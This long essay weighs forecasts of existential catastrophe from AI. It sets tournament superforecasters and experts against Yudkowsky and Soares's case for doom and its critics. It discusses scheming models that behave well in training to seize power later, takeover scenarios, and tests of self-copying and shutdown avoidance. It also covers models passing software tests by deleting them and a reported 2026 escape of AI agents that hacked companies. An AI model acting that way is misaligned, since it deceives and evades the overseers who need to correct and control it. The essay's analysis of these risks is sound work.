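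Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined narrowly as extinction or unrecoverable collapse. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

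Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap. The demanding definition of catastrophe explains only part of it. When the organisers asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic said 1% and the median worried participant said 32%.

The groups also agreed that powerful AI was coming. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and worried participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

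These dates reflected different views of history. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought of the arrival of humans on most continents, which was often followed by the extinction of large mammals. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

Over a thousand years the gap almost disappears, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. But this question also counted AI misalignment halving the human population and AI causing average well-being to fall below 4 out of 10, so the close medians don't necessarily mean that the groups disagree only about timing. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, nearly twenty times their 0.12% estimate. The additional outcomes must explain some of that difference, and the rest may be because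 the sceptics expect the danger to come late.

The sceptics didn't think their numbers were reassuring. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The sceptics said that demonstrations would move them more than theory, but neither side's forecasts suggest that a few years of events will settle much. One of the best tests the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. As an example of an informative question, Rosenberg and colleagues describe one that would raise a sceptic's estimate from 1% to about 3.4% if a worrying event happened and lower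 it to 0.4% if it didn't.

### Estimates in 2026

By 2026 superforecasters thought AI was likely to cause serious harm. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing group of 339 experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), along with superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The institute reported that the median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%.

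Superforecasters can expect such harm and still think a global catastrophe unlikely if they trust people to respond. Some respondents wrote that they expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity. This is reasonable, and aviation became safe this way, but it depends on the smaller disasters coming first and on governments acting in time.

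The survey closed on June 10, so its answers don't reflect what people learned about AI later that summer. In a post for the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) describe AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet and started hacking other companies in July. The agents also worked together to acquire resources, which is part of what the 2023 sceptics had said would count as evidence. A sceptic who means to update on demonstrations should have raised their estimate at least a little.

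In September the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models similar questions. Their combined estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2100 figure is almost six times the superforecasters' 2.13% from 2022 and more than double the 5% that the institute's human experts had given a few months earlier. According to the institute, a model had matched superforecasters in July on ForecastBench, the institute's own forecasting test.

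So skill on ordinary questions doesn't always come with a low estimate of AI risk. But the models' estimates aren't strong evidence of the risk itself, because the models learned from human writing and may be repeating the experts' side of an old argument, and because their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander (2026) also notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers don't yet know how far the models' success carries over to less traditional questions.

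### Good forecasters with a high estimate

In 2022, eleven members of Samotsvety, a successful forecasting group to which Sempere belongs, estimated the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came before sufficiently advanced AI. Their combined estimate was 25%, calculated by dropping the highest and lowest answers and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. The members disagreed widely, with individual answers ranging from 3% to 91.5%.

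Samotsvety's forecasters also gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070. The tournament's superforecasters, given nearly the same assumption, gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. Samotsvety's question was broader and had no deadline for the catastrophe, but those differences seem unlikely to explain all of the 38-fold gap.

Selection probably explains some of the difference between Samotsvety's estimates and the superforecasters'. Samotsvety recruited most of its members for their records but added some through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism. The five forecasters who hadn't been heavily involved in that movement before joining gave lower figures, 14% for takeover and 23% for catastrophe given AGI. Five people is a tiny sample, but even their 14% is far above the superforecasters' estimate.

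Preparation might matter as well. Most of the group had read or skimmed Joe Carlsmith's long report on power-seeking AI, and they discussed it section by section over several weeks. This may have corrected their ignorance, or it may have exposed them too heavily to one side's best work. The sceptics of 2023 spent 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views, but the organisers had picked them for being sceptical. Neither group shows what a typical superforecaster would believe after the same amount of study.

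### How the AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports, and both did far better than educated members of the public. On AI both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened:

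| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because they all stem from the same general improvement in language models. Multiplying the probabilities in each column treats them as independent and makes them about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters', which overstates the evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. The evidence is probably closer in strength to that from a single question, where the result was two to four times as likely on the experts' figures.

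The superforecasters' caution helped them on climate technology. Both groups were too optimistic, but the superforecasters were less so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

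Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. This is a good reason to start from the status quo when a forecaster has no special knowledge of the subject. But performance on AI benchmarks was plainly changing, and the superforecasters would have done better to expect more change.

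In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of results and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year in combined revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

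Experts also made some large errors. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

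The superforecasters did respond to their mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 their median date for general AI, if it comes this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. Someone who promises to update on strong evidence should do this, although it would have been more useful before the evidence was so obvious.

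Even the updated forecasts were soon out of date. The survey asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The questions used a success rate of 80%. When the survey opened on April 20 the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR gave a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd had forecast 6 hours by the end of the year and in October thought this was on track. (METR also publishes horizons at 50% success. They are longer, because the standard is easier, so they can't be used to score these forecasts.)

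The median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 8-hour horizon at 80% success in 2028, and the median expert expected it in 2030. If Todd's figure of 6 hours proves right, reaching 8 hours will take less than half a doubling, so both forecasts will probably prove too late.

Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, made the same mistake about AI forecasting. In 2025, he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and suspected that they might be the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing new insights. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought the models were close to the top human forecasters, and that their success on open mathematical problems had removed that doubt.

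### Failed predictions by worried people

The other side has also made wrong predictions. In the late 1990s, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. A few years later, he thought his small team might build AI beyond human level by around 2010. One tournament team advised against giving Yudkowsky's views much weight because of this sort of history, which it called his "track record of incorrect predictions".

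The nanotechnology forecast matters more than an ordinary wrong forecast because it has the same structure as the present argument about AI, in which a powerful technology arrives suddenly and everyone dies unless someone prepares in time. It is fair to trust this kind of reasoning less from someone who has used it before and been wrong. But he was very young when he made the forecast, and other people have since reached similar conclusions about AI from different evidence.

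More recent forecasts by people worried about AI have been more accurate. *AI 2027* is a scenario of extremely fast AI development, and by Todd's account events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as it described. But it underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, projecting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. It has been more accurate than the superforecasters about the speed of AI, but forecasts of the catastrophe that many of its readers worry about remain untested.

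The absence of a catastrophe doesn't test the superforecasters' low estimates much either. In 2022 they gave a 0.01% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, and the experts gave 0.35%. If no such catastrophe happens by then, the superforecasters will have given that result a 99.99% chance and the experts 99.65%. The ratio is 1.003, which is almost no evidence for one group over the other. Years without a catastrophe are strong evidence only against people who said one was likely by now.

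### From errors about capability to errors about catastrophe

Underestimating AI progress lowers an estimate of catastrophe most directly by making powerful AI seem further away. When the superforecasters of 2022 assumed AGI by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. If they changed only their view of AI's speed, their estimate would therefore still be about 1%, compared with the 6% that experts gave on the same assumption. The 2023 sceptics had even less to concede on timing, since they already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100 and still put existential catastrophe at 0.12%.

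The institute's 2026 experts gave an estimate for 2100 that was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, which suggests a correction of similar size. Raising the superforecasters' numbers by a factor of four or five would be a large correction, but it would still leave them below Yudkowsky's.

The errors could matter more as evidence of how forecasters reason. If they missed rapid progress in AI because they assume that the world changes slowly, they may be making the same mistake when they assume that power will pass to AI slowly or that governments will have time to react. The sceptics' date of 2450 for AI displacing humans rests on such an assumption and deserves less trust than it did in 2023.

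But AI's capabilities have so far grown faster than their effects on the world. Todd points out that most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and that they were right. A world where AI solves long-standing open problems in mathematics while most of the economy carries on as before is close to the one the sceptics described, in which AI gets very clever long before it gets much power. That could change quickly once AI no longer needs people to put its work to use.

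The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the questions with known answers and their beliefs about long-term risks, so the tournament data are no reason to prefer either camp's risk estimates because of its record. Neither the superforecasters' good general record nor their bad record on AI can establish whether the right figure is 0.38% or 20%.

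For someone who defers to the superforecasters but now thinks AGI by 2070 is likely, the relevant median from 2022 is about 1%, not 0.38%. Both figures cover only extinction or near-extinction. Anyone who also counts permanent loss of control as a catastrophe would need a higher estimate, but the tournament doesn't give a figure for the increase.

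## Why those most concerned think surprises will not save us

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AI to surprise them. In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky said that he was certainly wrong about something and that he hadn't seen ChatGPT coming. Many forecasters would lower a high estimate of catastrophe after admitting this. Yudkowsky and Soares remain nearly certain of catastrophe because they think most surprises would either make AI harder to control or not change the outcome.

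### What the book claims

Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, is about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They write that if anyone builds one with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Yudkowsky told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, as Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

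Taken literally, the 99.5% is a stronger claim than the book's title, which is conditional. The remaining 0.5% would have to cover a lasting ban on superintelligence, Roose dying of a heart attack first, and every possible mistake in the argument. The figure makes more sense as a rough way of saying that Yudkowsky sees no way to avoid catastrophe.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks critics of the book confuse two claims. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a response to the philosophy blogger who put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, Harms writes that the book claims everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with modern methods, but doesn't claim that readers should be more than 90% confident of this. Similarly, when a mechanic tells a driver that the brakes will fail, the driver still has to decide how far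 to trust the mechanic. Harms even thinks that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake, because nobody should become extremely confident about a wild and controversial topic from a single book.

This is a fair defence of the book, since a reader can understand its argument, think it good, and still put the chance of catastrophe at 40%. But it doesn't justify Yudkowsky's 99.5% confidence, which would require a reason why his own possible errors shouldn't lower the number.

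### Being wrong about a rocket

Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022 that when engineers are fundamentally wrong about rocketry, their prototype usually explodes even earlier than they feared and in a way they didn't foresee, rather than going exactly where they wanted on half the fuel. He repeated the comparison in the 2023 interview, saying that he had to be wrong about something, but that people would survive only if he was wrong in a way that made the problem easier.

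A rocket works only if thousands of parts work together, so a mistaken belief about one of them is much more likely to break the rocket than to improve it. Yudkowsky thinks AI is similar, because training has to produce the goals developers intend, tests have to catch the cases where it doesn't, and safeguards have to keep working when the AI is smarter than the people who designed them.

He does discount for unknown unknowns, but he discounts the chance of success. His rule of thumb in 2022 was that if a plan for surviving AI seems to him totally certain to work in theory, it may have a 50% chance in practice, and if it seems to have a 40% chance, it has none. Under this rule, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% because their best plan looks 40% likely to work ends up near 100%.

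The rule is far too pessimistic for engineering in general. Neil Armstrong thought Apollo 11 had about an even chance of landing on the Moon at the first attempt, and it landed. But NASA had rehearsed the parts of that landing on several earlier missions, and could have tried again after a failure. Yudkowsky argues that with AI there may be no second attempt. He said in the interview that people could work out how to align a superintelligence if they had 50 years and unlimited retries, but that the first serious failure would kill everyone.

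*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* compares two kinds of situation, "default-success" and "default-failure". Flying on an airliner is default-success because decades of work have made it safe, and a crash usually takes several independent failures at once. Running a new program for the first time is default-failure because it usually crashes, and after the programmer fixes the first bug, a second one crashes it again. If a company's head of security thinks its systems are almost certainly insecure, it is no comfort that they don't fully understand the systems and so might be wrong.

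The post also argues that confident predictions of disaster are not always a mistake. People who said in February 2020 that covid would very probably be a disaster got many details wrong, but those errors didn't matter much.

Several readers replied that this assumes the thing in dispute, since sceptics and worried people disagree about whether AI belongs with airliners or with untested programs. One reader compared AI to a huge bomb that someone might build from a hypothetical chemical. In this comparison, the sceptic doubts that anyone can make or store the chemical, or that it would explode at all, rather than hoping that the bomb will be easy to defuse. The author agreed that the post alone shouldn't persuade a sceptic that the risk is high.

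This objection limits the rocket argument a good deal, because the argument is a reason not to expect help from surprises about a safety plan but has no bearing on surprises about the danger itself. If dangerous AI is on its way and a safety plan is all that protects people, a surprise about the plan will usually be bad. But a surprise about the danger can easily be good, such as finding that AI systems don't form long-term goals unless developers work hard to give them some.

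Helpful surprises also happen in engineering. In an online discussion of the analogy, one reader imagined a planner who sees that the heat of re-entry will destroy a spacecraft but doesn't think of inventing better heat-resistant tiles. The planner ends up too pessimistic, which is not unusual. Another reader answered that engineers get such tiles by looking for them. It would be strange for them to solve re-entry without noticing, just as it would have been strange for Edison to pick the best filament for a light bulb without thinking hard about filaments.

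The second reader still objected to the analogy because Yudkowsky isn't building the rocket. When builders are wrong, the job usually turns out harder than they thought. But Yudkowsky is an observer predicting that the rocket will explode, and outside observers overestimate difficulty fairly often. If he is wrong about how hard alignment is, it is probably easier than he thinks, because he already thinks it is about as hard as it could be.

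The best reply to this comes from a commenter on *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A*, who argues that even if the problem turns out to be weirder than anyone expected, it is still an engineering problem that almost any set of actions would fail to solve. That is true, but developers don't choose actions at random. How reassuring Yudkowsky's errors are depends on whether people who expected an easier problem have predicted AI better than he has. Commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* disagree about this. One said that Yudkowsky was surrounded by smart people who disagreed with him and had predicted AI's course pretty precisely. Another answered that this was basically just Paul Christiano, that the gap between him and Yudkowsky wasn't huge, and that Christiano had made mistakes too. The first commenter didn't accept that it was only Christiano, but the second still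 thought nobody had predicted AI's course precisely.

### Positive model violations

Yudkowsky doesn't rule out a helpful surprise. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat from September 2021, he called it a "positive model violation", or a "miracle", meaning that some part of his picture of the world turns out to be wrong in a way that helps.

A reader of the chat distinguished this from ordinary good luck. Winning the lottery with a ticket is a surprise, but winning it without one would mean that lotteries don't work as people think. Similarly, it would be a pleasant surprise if many AI researchers switched to safety work, but if AI systems accepted correction without being trained to, Yudkowsky's model of intelligence would be wrong.

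When asked whether the chance of a miracle saving humanity was more or less than 10%, Yudkowsky answered "less". He added that much of the reason was how unprepared people were to take advantage of one. A miracle would help only if people could use it. If, for example, there were a 30% chance of a helpful discovery and a 20% chance that anyone could use it, the chance of rescue would be only 6%. That low figure would reflect a judgement about institutions as much as one about AI.

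In the chat, Yudkowsky expected any miracle to need a lot of further work before it could be used, perhaps while a leading company held a two-year lead over its rivals. During that time, the company's researchers would have to avoid publishing their results and keep others from stealing the code. He wanted AI companies to set up small closed teams of trustworthy people in advance, because he thought any world that made use of a miracle would probably need them.

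Yudkowsky also warned against choosing a miracle and planning around it. People who meet an unpleasant fact tend to reason that if it is true they are doomed anyway, so they may as well assume it is false. They then do the same with the next unpleasant fact. If three such assumptions each have an independent 20% chance of being true, there is only a 0.8% chance that the plan fits the real world. Yudkowsky thinks the survivors, if there are any, will have kept planning for the world they actually expected and noticed when it changed.

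The weak point is his view that these violations are so rare. People understand lotteries well enough to be sure that nobody wins without a ticket, but they understand the future of AI, politics and human nature much less well. The same reader concluded that we should expect some violations, both good and bad.

Some good surprises could come from society. Kraus thinks job losses, scams and attacks involving AI could alarm the public long before superintelligence arrives, and that governments might then act. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the book's online material that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". In the interview, Yudkowsky gave the example of covid, which killed about a million Americans but, as far as he could tell, didn't teach the health authorities much. Kraus replies that such a sweeping statement would need a book of its own. His objection is fair, because governments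 have responded well to some shocks. For example, after chemists discovered that common refrigerants were destroying the ozone layer, countries agreed within a few years to phase them out.

*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* gives a more moderate version of this reasoning, using numbers that the author considers not crazy but doesn't hold. In this version, a safety researcher has a model that gives a 99% chance of catastrophe (AI takeover or human extinction). The researcher thinks the model is almost certainly wrong, but also that almost all technical surprises would be bad. Still, regulation might delay advanced AI by ten years, or research into how AI systems work internally might go better than expected and give clearer warnings. Each such possibility is unlikely, but together they add up to about 10%, so the researcher's overall estimate of catastrophe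 is 90%.

The formula estimate = w × p + (1 − w) × r shows how little of this 90% comes from the model. Suppose "almost certainly wrong" means that the model has a 10% chance of being right. Then

0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × r = 90%,

so r, the probability of catastrophe if the model is wrong, is about 89%. The researcher has hardly any faith in the model and expects catastrophe anyway. Somebody who wants to change the researcher's mind would do better to argue about what happens when the model fails than to look for holes in it.

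### The narrow target

The main reason to expect surprises to be bad is that very few of the goals an AI could have would be good for people. Yudkowsky pictures all possible minds as a giant sphere, with every human in one tiny part of it. The sphere also contains other minds that are as kind as people or kinder, but developers don't know how to select one. An AI with almost any other goal could achieve more of it by using the atoms and energy people need, so it would have a reason to take them even if it had nothing against people.

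If this is right, not knowing what an AI will want is itself alarming. Suppose one goal in a thousand leaves room for people. Someone who doesn't know which goal the AI will get, and treats them all as equally likely, should put the chance of disaster at 99.9%. Ignorance here pushes the estimate almost to certainty, rather than towards the middle as people usually expect.

Learning from human writing doesn't solve this, according to one of the book's online answers, *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* Some drives loosely connected to human concepts might survive in a superintelligence, but most ways of getting something people care about into an AI would still end badly, because caring in exactly the right way "is a narrow target". Yudkowsky's wild guess is that an AI trained to predict people might come to like tiny things that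 count as human by its standards and are much easier to predict.

His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored only passing on genes, yet it produced people who use condoms. It also gave them a taste for honey and fatty meat, which kept their ancestors alive, and that taste now leads them to eat ice cream. Selecting a mind for one result does not guarantee that it will want that result.

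Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized the counting part of this reasoning in 2024. They mainly disputed the claim that training will probably produce schemers, AIs that behave well during training in order to get power later, because so many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme. They showed that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks shouldn't work. Suppose a network is trained to tell cats from dogs. Of the rules that fit every training photo, vastly more fail on new photos than work on them. If training picked one of these rules evenly at random, the network would do no better on new photos than a coin toss. Real networks do well because training strongly favors some rules over others.

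The number of bad goals therefore means little unless we know how likely training is to produce each goal. In the example with a thousand goals, if training were 1,000 times as likely to produce the one good goal as any particular bad one, the chance of disaster would fall from 99.9% to about 50%.

Evan Hubinger answered that Belrose and Pope had counted rules when they should have counted settings of a network's internal numbers, which are what training directly selects. Far more of those settings produce simple rules than complicated ones. Counting them leads to the correct prediction that networks can handle new photos, and Hubinger thinks it still leaves a case for expecting schemers.

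I think the strongest point for the worried side is one that neither count settles.

A network that wants what is good for people behaves nearly the same in training as one that wants their approval, so either can do well on new examples of the same kind. Harms gives the example of slaveholders who train an AI by rewarding the answers they like. The AI would learn to argue for slavery reliably, even on questions it had never seen.

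Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than evolution, because developers can shape AI deliberately. If careful, friendly people bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he would expect the breeding to work across the current range of human behavior, and perhaps to fail only far beyond current human abilities. One reply is that a breeder starts with a dog, whose basic nature is already fixed, while AI training starts with no such creature. Another commenter thought AI training had the advantage, because developers can give a network billions of examples of what they want, while nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. But developers still have to choose the right examples.

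People also disagree about how exact an AI's values need to be. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that AI has learned from examples what a human face looks like, which is complicated. Soares replied that if people ask such a system for the most facelike image possible, the result doesn't look very human. Similarly, an AI could have a good idea of human welfare and still ruin it by pushing that idea to an extreme. This reply only works for an AI that pushes its goals to extremes, though, and AI Impacts doubts that companies will have reason to build one. A useful assistant has to pursue goals in some sense, but it doesn't need a zealous drive to control the universe.

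Existing AI systems provide some evidence, but the two sides interpret it differently. The blogger whom Harms answers called today's models "nice and friendly". Harms pointed to chatbots that had flattered or threatened their users, and argued that the rest mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. The blogger then conceded that earlier models were not so much nice as not agentic, meaning that they didn't act on goals of their own. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one participant noted that current models less often "pass" a software test by deleting it than older ones did, and took this as a sign that developers can move a model's preferences towards real success. The reply was that nobody knows what preferences current models have, or has a reliable way of choosing them. Both can be true, because a developer can make an unwanted behaviour less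 frequent without knowing what replaced it.

### Predicting the end without the path

A club player playing Stockfish, a top chess program, can't predict its moves, because that would take someone at least as good as Stockfish. But the player can predict that Stockfish will win. Yudkowsky thinks people are in the same position with a superintelligence. If someone describes a future in which everyone is still alive, he asks why the AI settled for that outcome when it could have reached one that served its goals better.

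The comparison works for chess because everyone knows Stockfish's goal. A superintelligence's goals are unknown, so Yudkowsky also needs the narrow-target argument to conclude that people would die. If the AI's goals left room for people, it could achieve them completely and people would still be alive. Someone who doubts the narrow-target argument should therefore also trust the chess comparison less, rather than treat it as separate support.

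Chess also gives both sides equal forces. A beginner with a full set of pieces can beat Stockfish if Stockfish has only a king. Kraus similarly argues that an AI's intelligence isn't the same as power. People could tighten security at AI companies and biology laboratories, and use cheap AI systems to watch the more capable ones. By the time a superintelligence appears, there could also be billions of other capable AI agents that it would have to defeat or win over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on the human side. They compare a war with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

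Being more intelligent helps more with some tasks than others. A reader of *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* gave the example of tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence could do no better than a careful child. If much of the real world is like that, people could defend themselves with AI that is weaker and easier to restrict. Inventing weapons and deceiving people seem more like chess, where greater intelligence does help, but a takeover might also depend on slow work such as building factories.

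A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* accepted that an endpoint is sometimes easier to predict than the steps towards it, but hadn't seen Yudkowsky give a reasonable argument that this applies to his view of AI. The commenter agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but this is a much weaker claim than that doom is more than 80% likely this century unless the world pauses.

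Predictions of human extinction are also hard to check before it happens. Yudkowsky made a fairly precise one, that superintelligence will kill everyone before weaker AIs have killed a million people. He would be wrong if weaker AIs killed a million people first, but years without a catastrophe wouldn't count against him.

In the book's takeover story, the developers of a fictional AI called Sable do no real safety testing, and no one suspects an AI when Sable later starts a plague. Kraus finds these assumptions unrealistic. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly say that the story illustrates only one way a takeover could happen. But if errors about how it happens never count against their prediction of catastrophe, then events that match the story shouldn't count much in favor of that prediction either.

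Kraus thinks the real disagreement is whether there will be a sharp break between AI that people can safely study and AI that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think there will be, and that relying on earlier safety tests would be like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. If AI improves gradually instead, developers can use each generation to help make the next one safe. Even gradual progress wouldn't satisfy one participant in the 2026 discussion, who compared it to building a wall to keep out a clever thief, then a better wall after the thief climbs the first, while also making the thief cleverer.

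### Escapes nobody has listed

Harms says that this pessimism comes from many years of looking for solutions and finding none. That is evidence that solutions are hard to find, but its strength depends on how good the search was, because the search may have missed places where a solution exists.

A 2025 LessWrong post named the mistake of ruling out every possibility you can think of and then treating the question as settled "exhaustive free association". Someone would make this mistake about AI if they rejected every known way of surviving and concluded that survival is impossible.

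Bayes' rule shows how thorough the search has to be. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a workable way out exists. If their search had a 50% chance of finding it, then finding nothing lowers that to

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3.

Getting down to 10% would require a search with about an 89% chance of finding a way out if one existed. Yudkowsky and Soares have searched for a long time, but some ways out may depend on AI techniques that didn't exist for most of that period.

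Optimists make the same mistake. A person can reject engineered plagues, robot armies and nuclear war as ways for AI to kill everyone, run out of ideas, and conclude that people are safe. One commenter with experience of superforecasters said this was quite common among them, including early in the covid pandemic. Harms likewise argues that the story in which humans stay in power rests on many assumptions, and that nobody should think they have listed all the ways it could fail. (Soares has argued separately that catastrophe can come about in many ways.)

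Unlisted possibilities can therefore lower a high estimate or raise a low one. If there is a 5% chance of a way out that nobody has thought of, and it would certainly work, an estimate of 99.5% falls to about 94.5%. If there is instead a 5% chance of an unlisted route to disaster, the blogger's 2.6% rises to about 7.5%. Yudkowsky would probably call a 5% chance of rescue too high, since a way out helps only if somebody notices it and is ready to use it. But his estimate of 99.5% leaves room for at most a 0.5% chance of rescue.

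## Those who think the uncertainty is too deep for a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound basis for any estimate of extinction from AI. Their argument applies to Yudkowsky's 99.5% as much as to the superforecasters' 0.38%. If they are right, a forecaster who goes from 50% to 20% to allow for unknown unknowns gains nothing, because the 20% is as much a guess as the 50%.

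Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on such forecasts. They don't mind academics or companies making them, and they largely accept that a unique event can have a probability. But a government that stops people from releasing AI models openly has to justify this to those who lose by it, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecaster's hunch is enough.

### No past cases, no theory and no track record

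Most estimates of risk come from past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might change by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

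A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate how often large impacts happen by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. AI has no theory like this. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

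The remaining reason to trust forecasters is their track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second badly overestimates very rare events. But if the two forecast separate sets of ordinary questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. Both are common ways of scoring forecasts.

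Their conclusion that nobody could detect this kind of overestimation goes too far. A test using only rare events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and was right to do so, about three should happen, and the chance of none happening would be only 5%. But nobody can find 300 events similar enough to AI catastrophe. Skill at forecasting bank failures or volcanic eruptions might not carry over, so the problem of past cases applies here too.

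Their argument also applies to discounts. In the formula estimate = w × p + (1 − w) × r, a detailed model might supply p, the risk if the model is right, but not w, the chance that it is right, or r, the risk if it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that any forecaster who allows for unknown unknowns ends up with a guess, however careful the model was. This is a good reason not to report a discounted estimate to two decimal places, but it doesn't justify skipping the discount, because a forecaster who reports p unchanged has guessed that w is 100%.

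The two have since described AI as a bigger force, though they haven't joined calls for a halt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 10, 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but want to measure progress towards it. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents.

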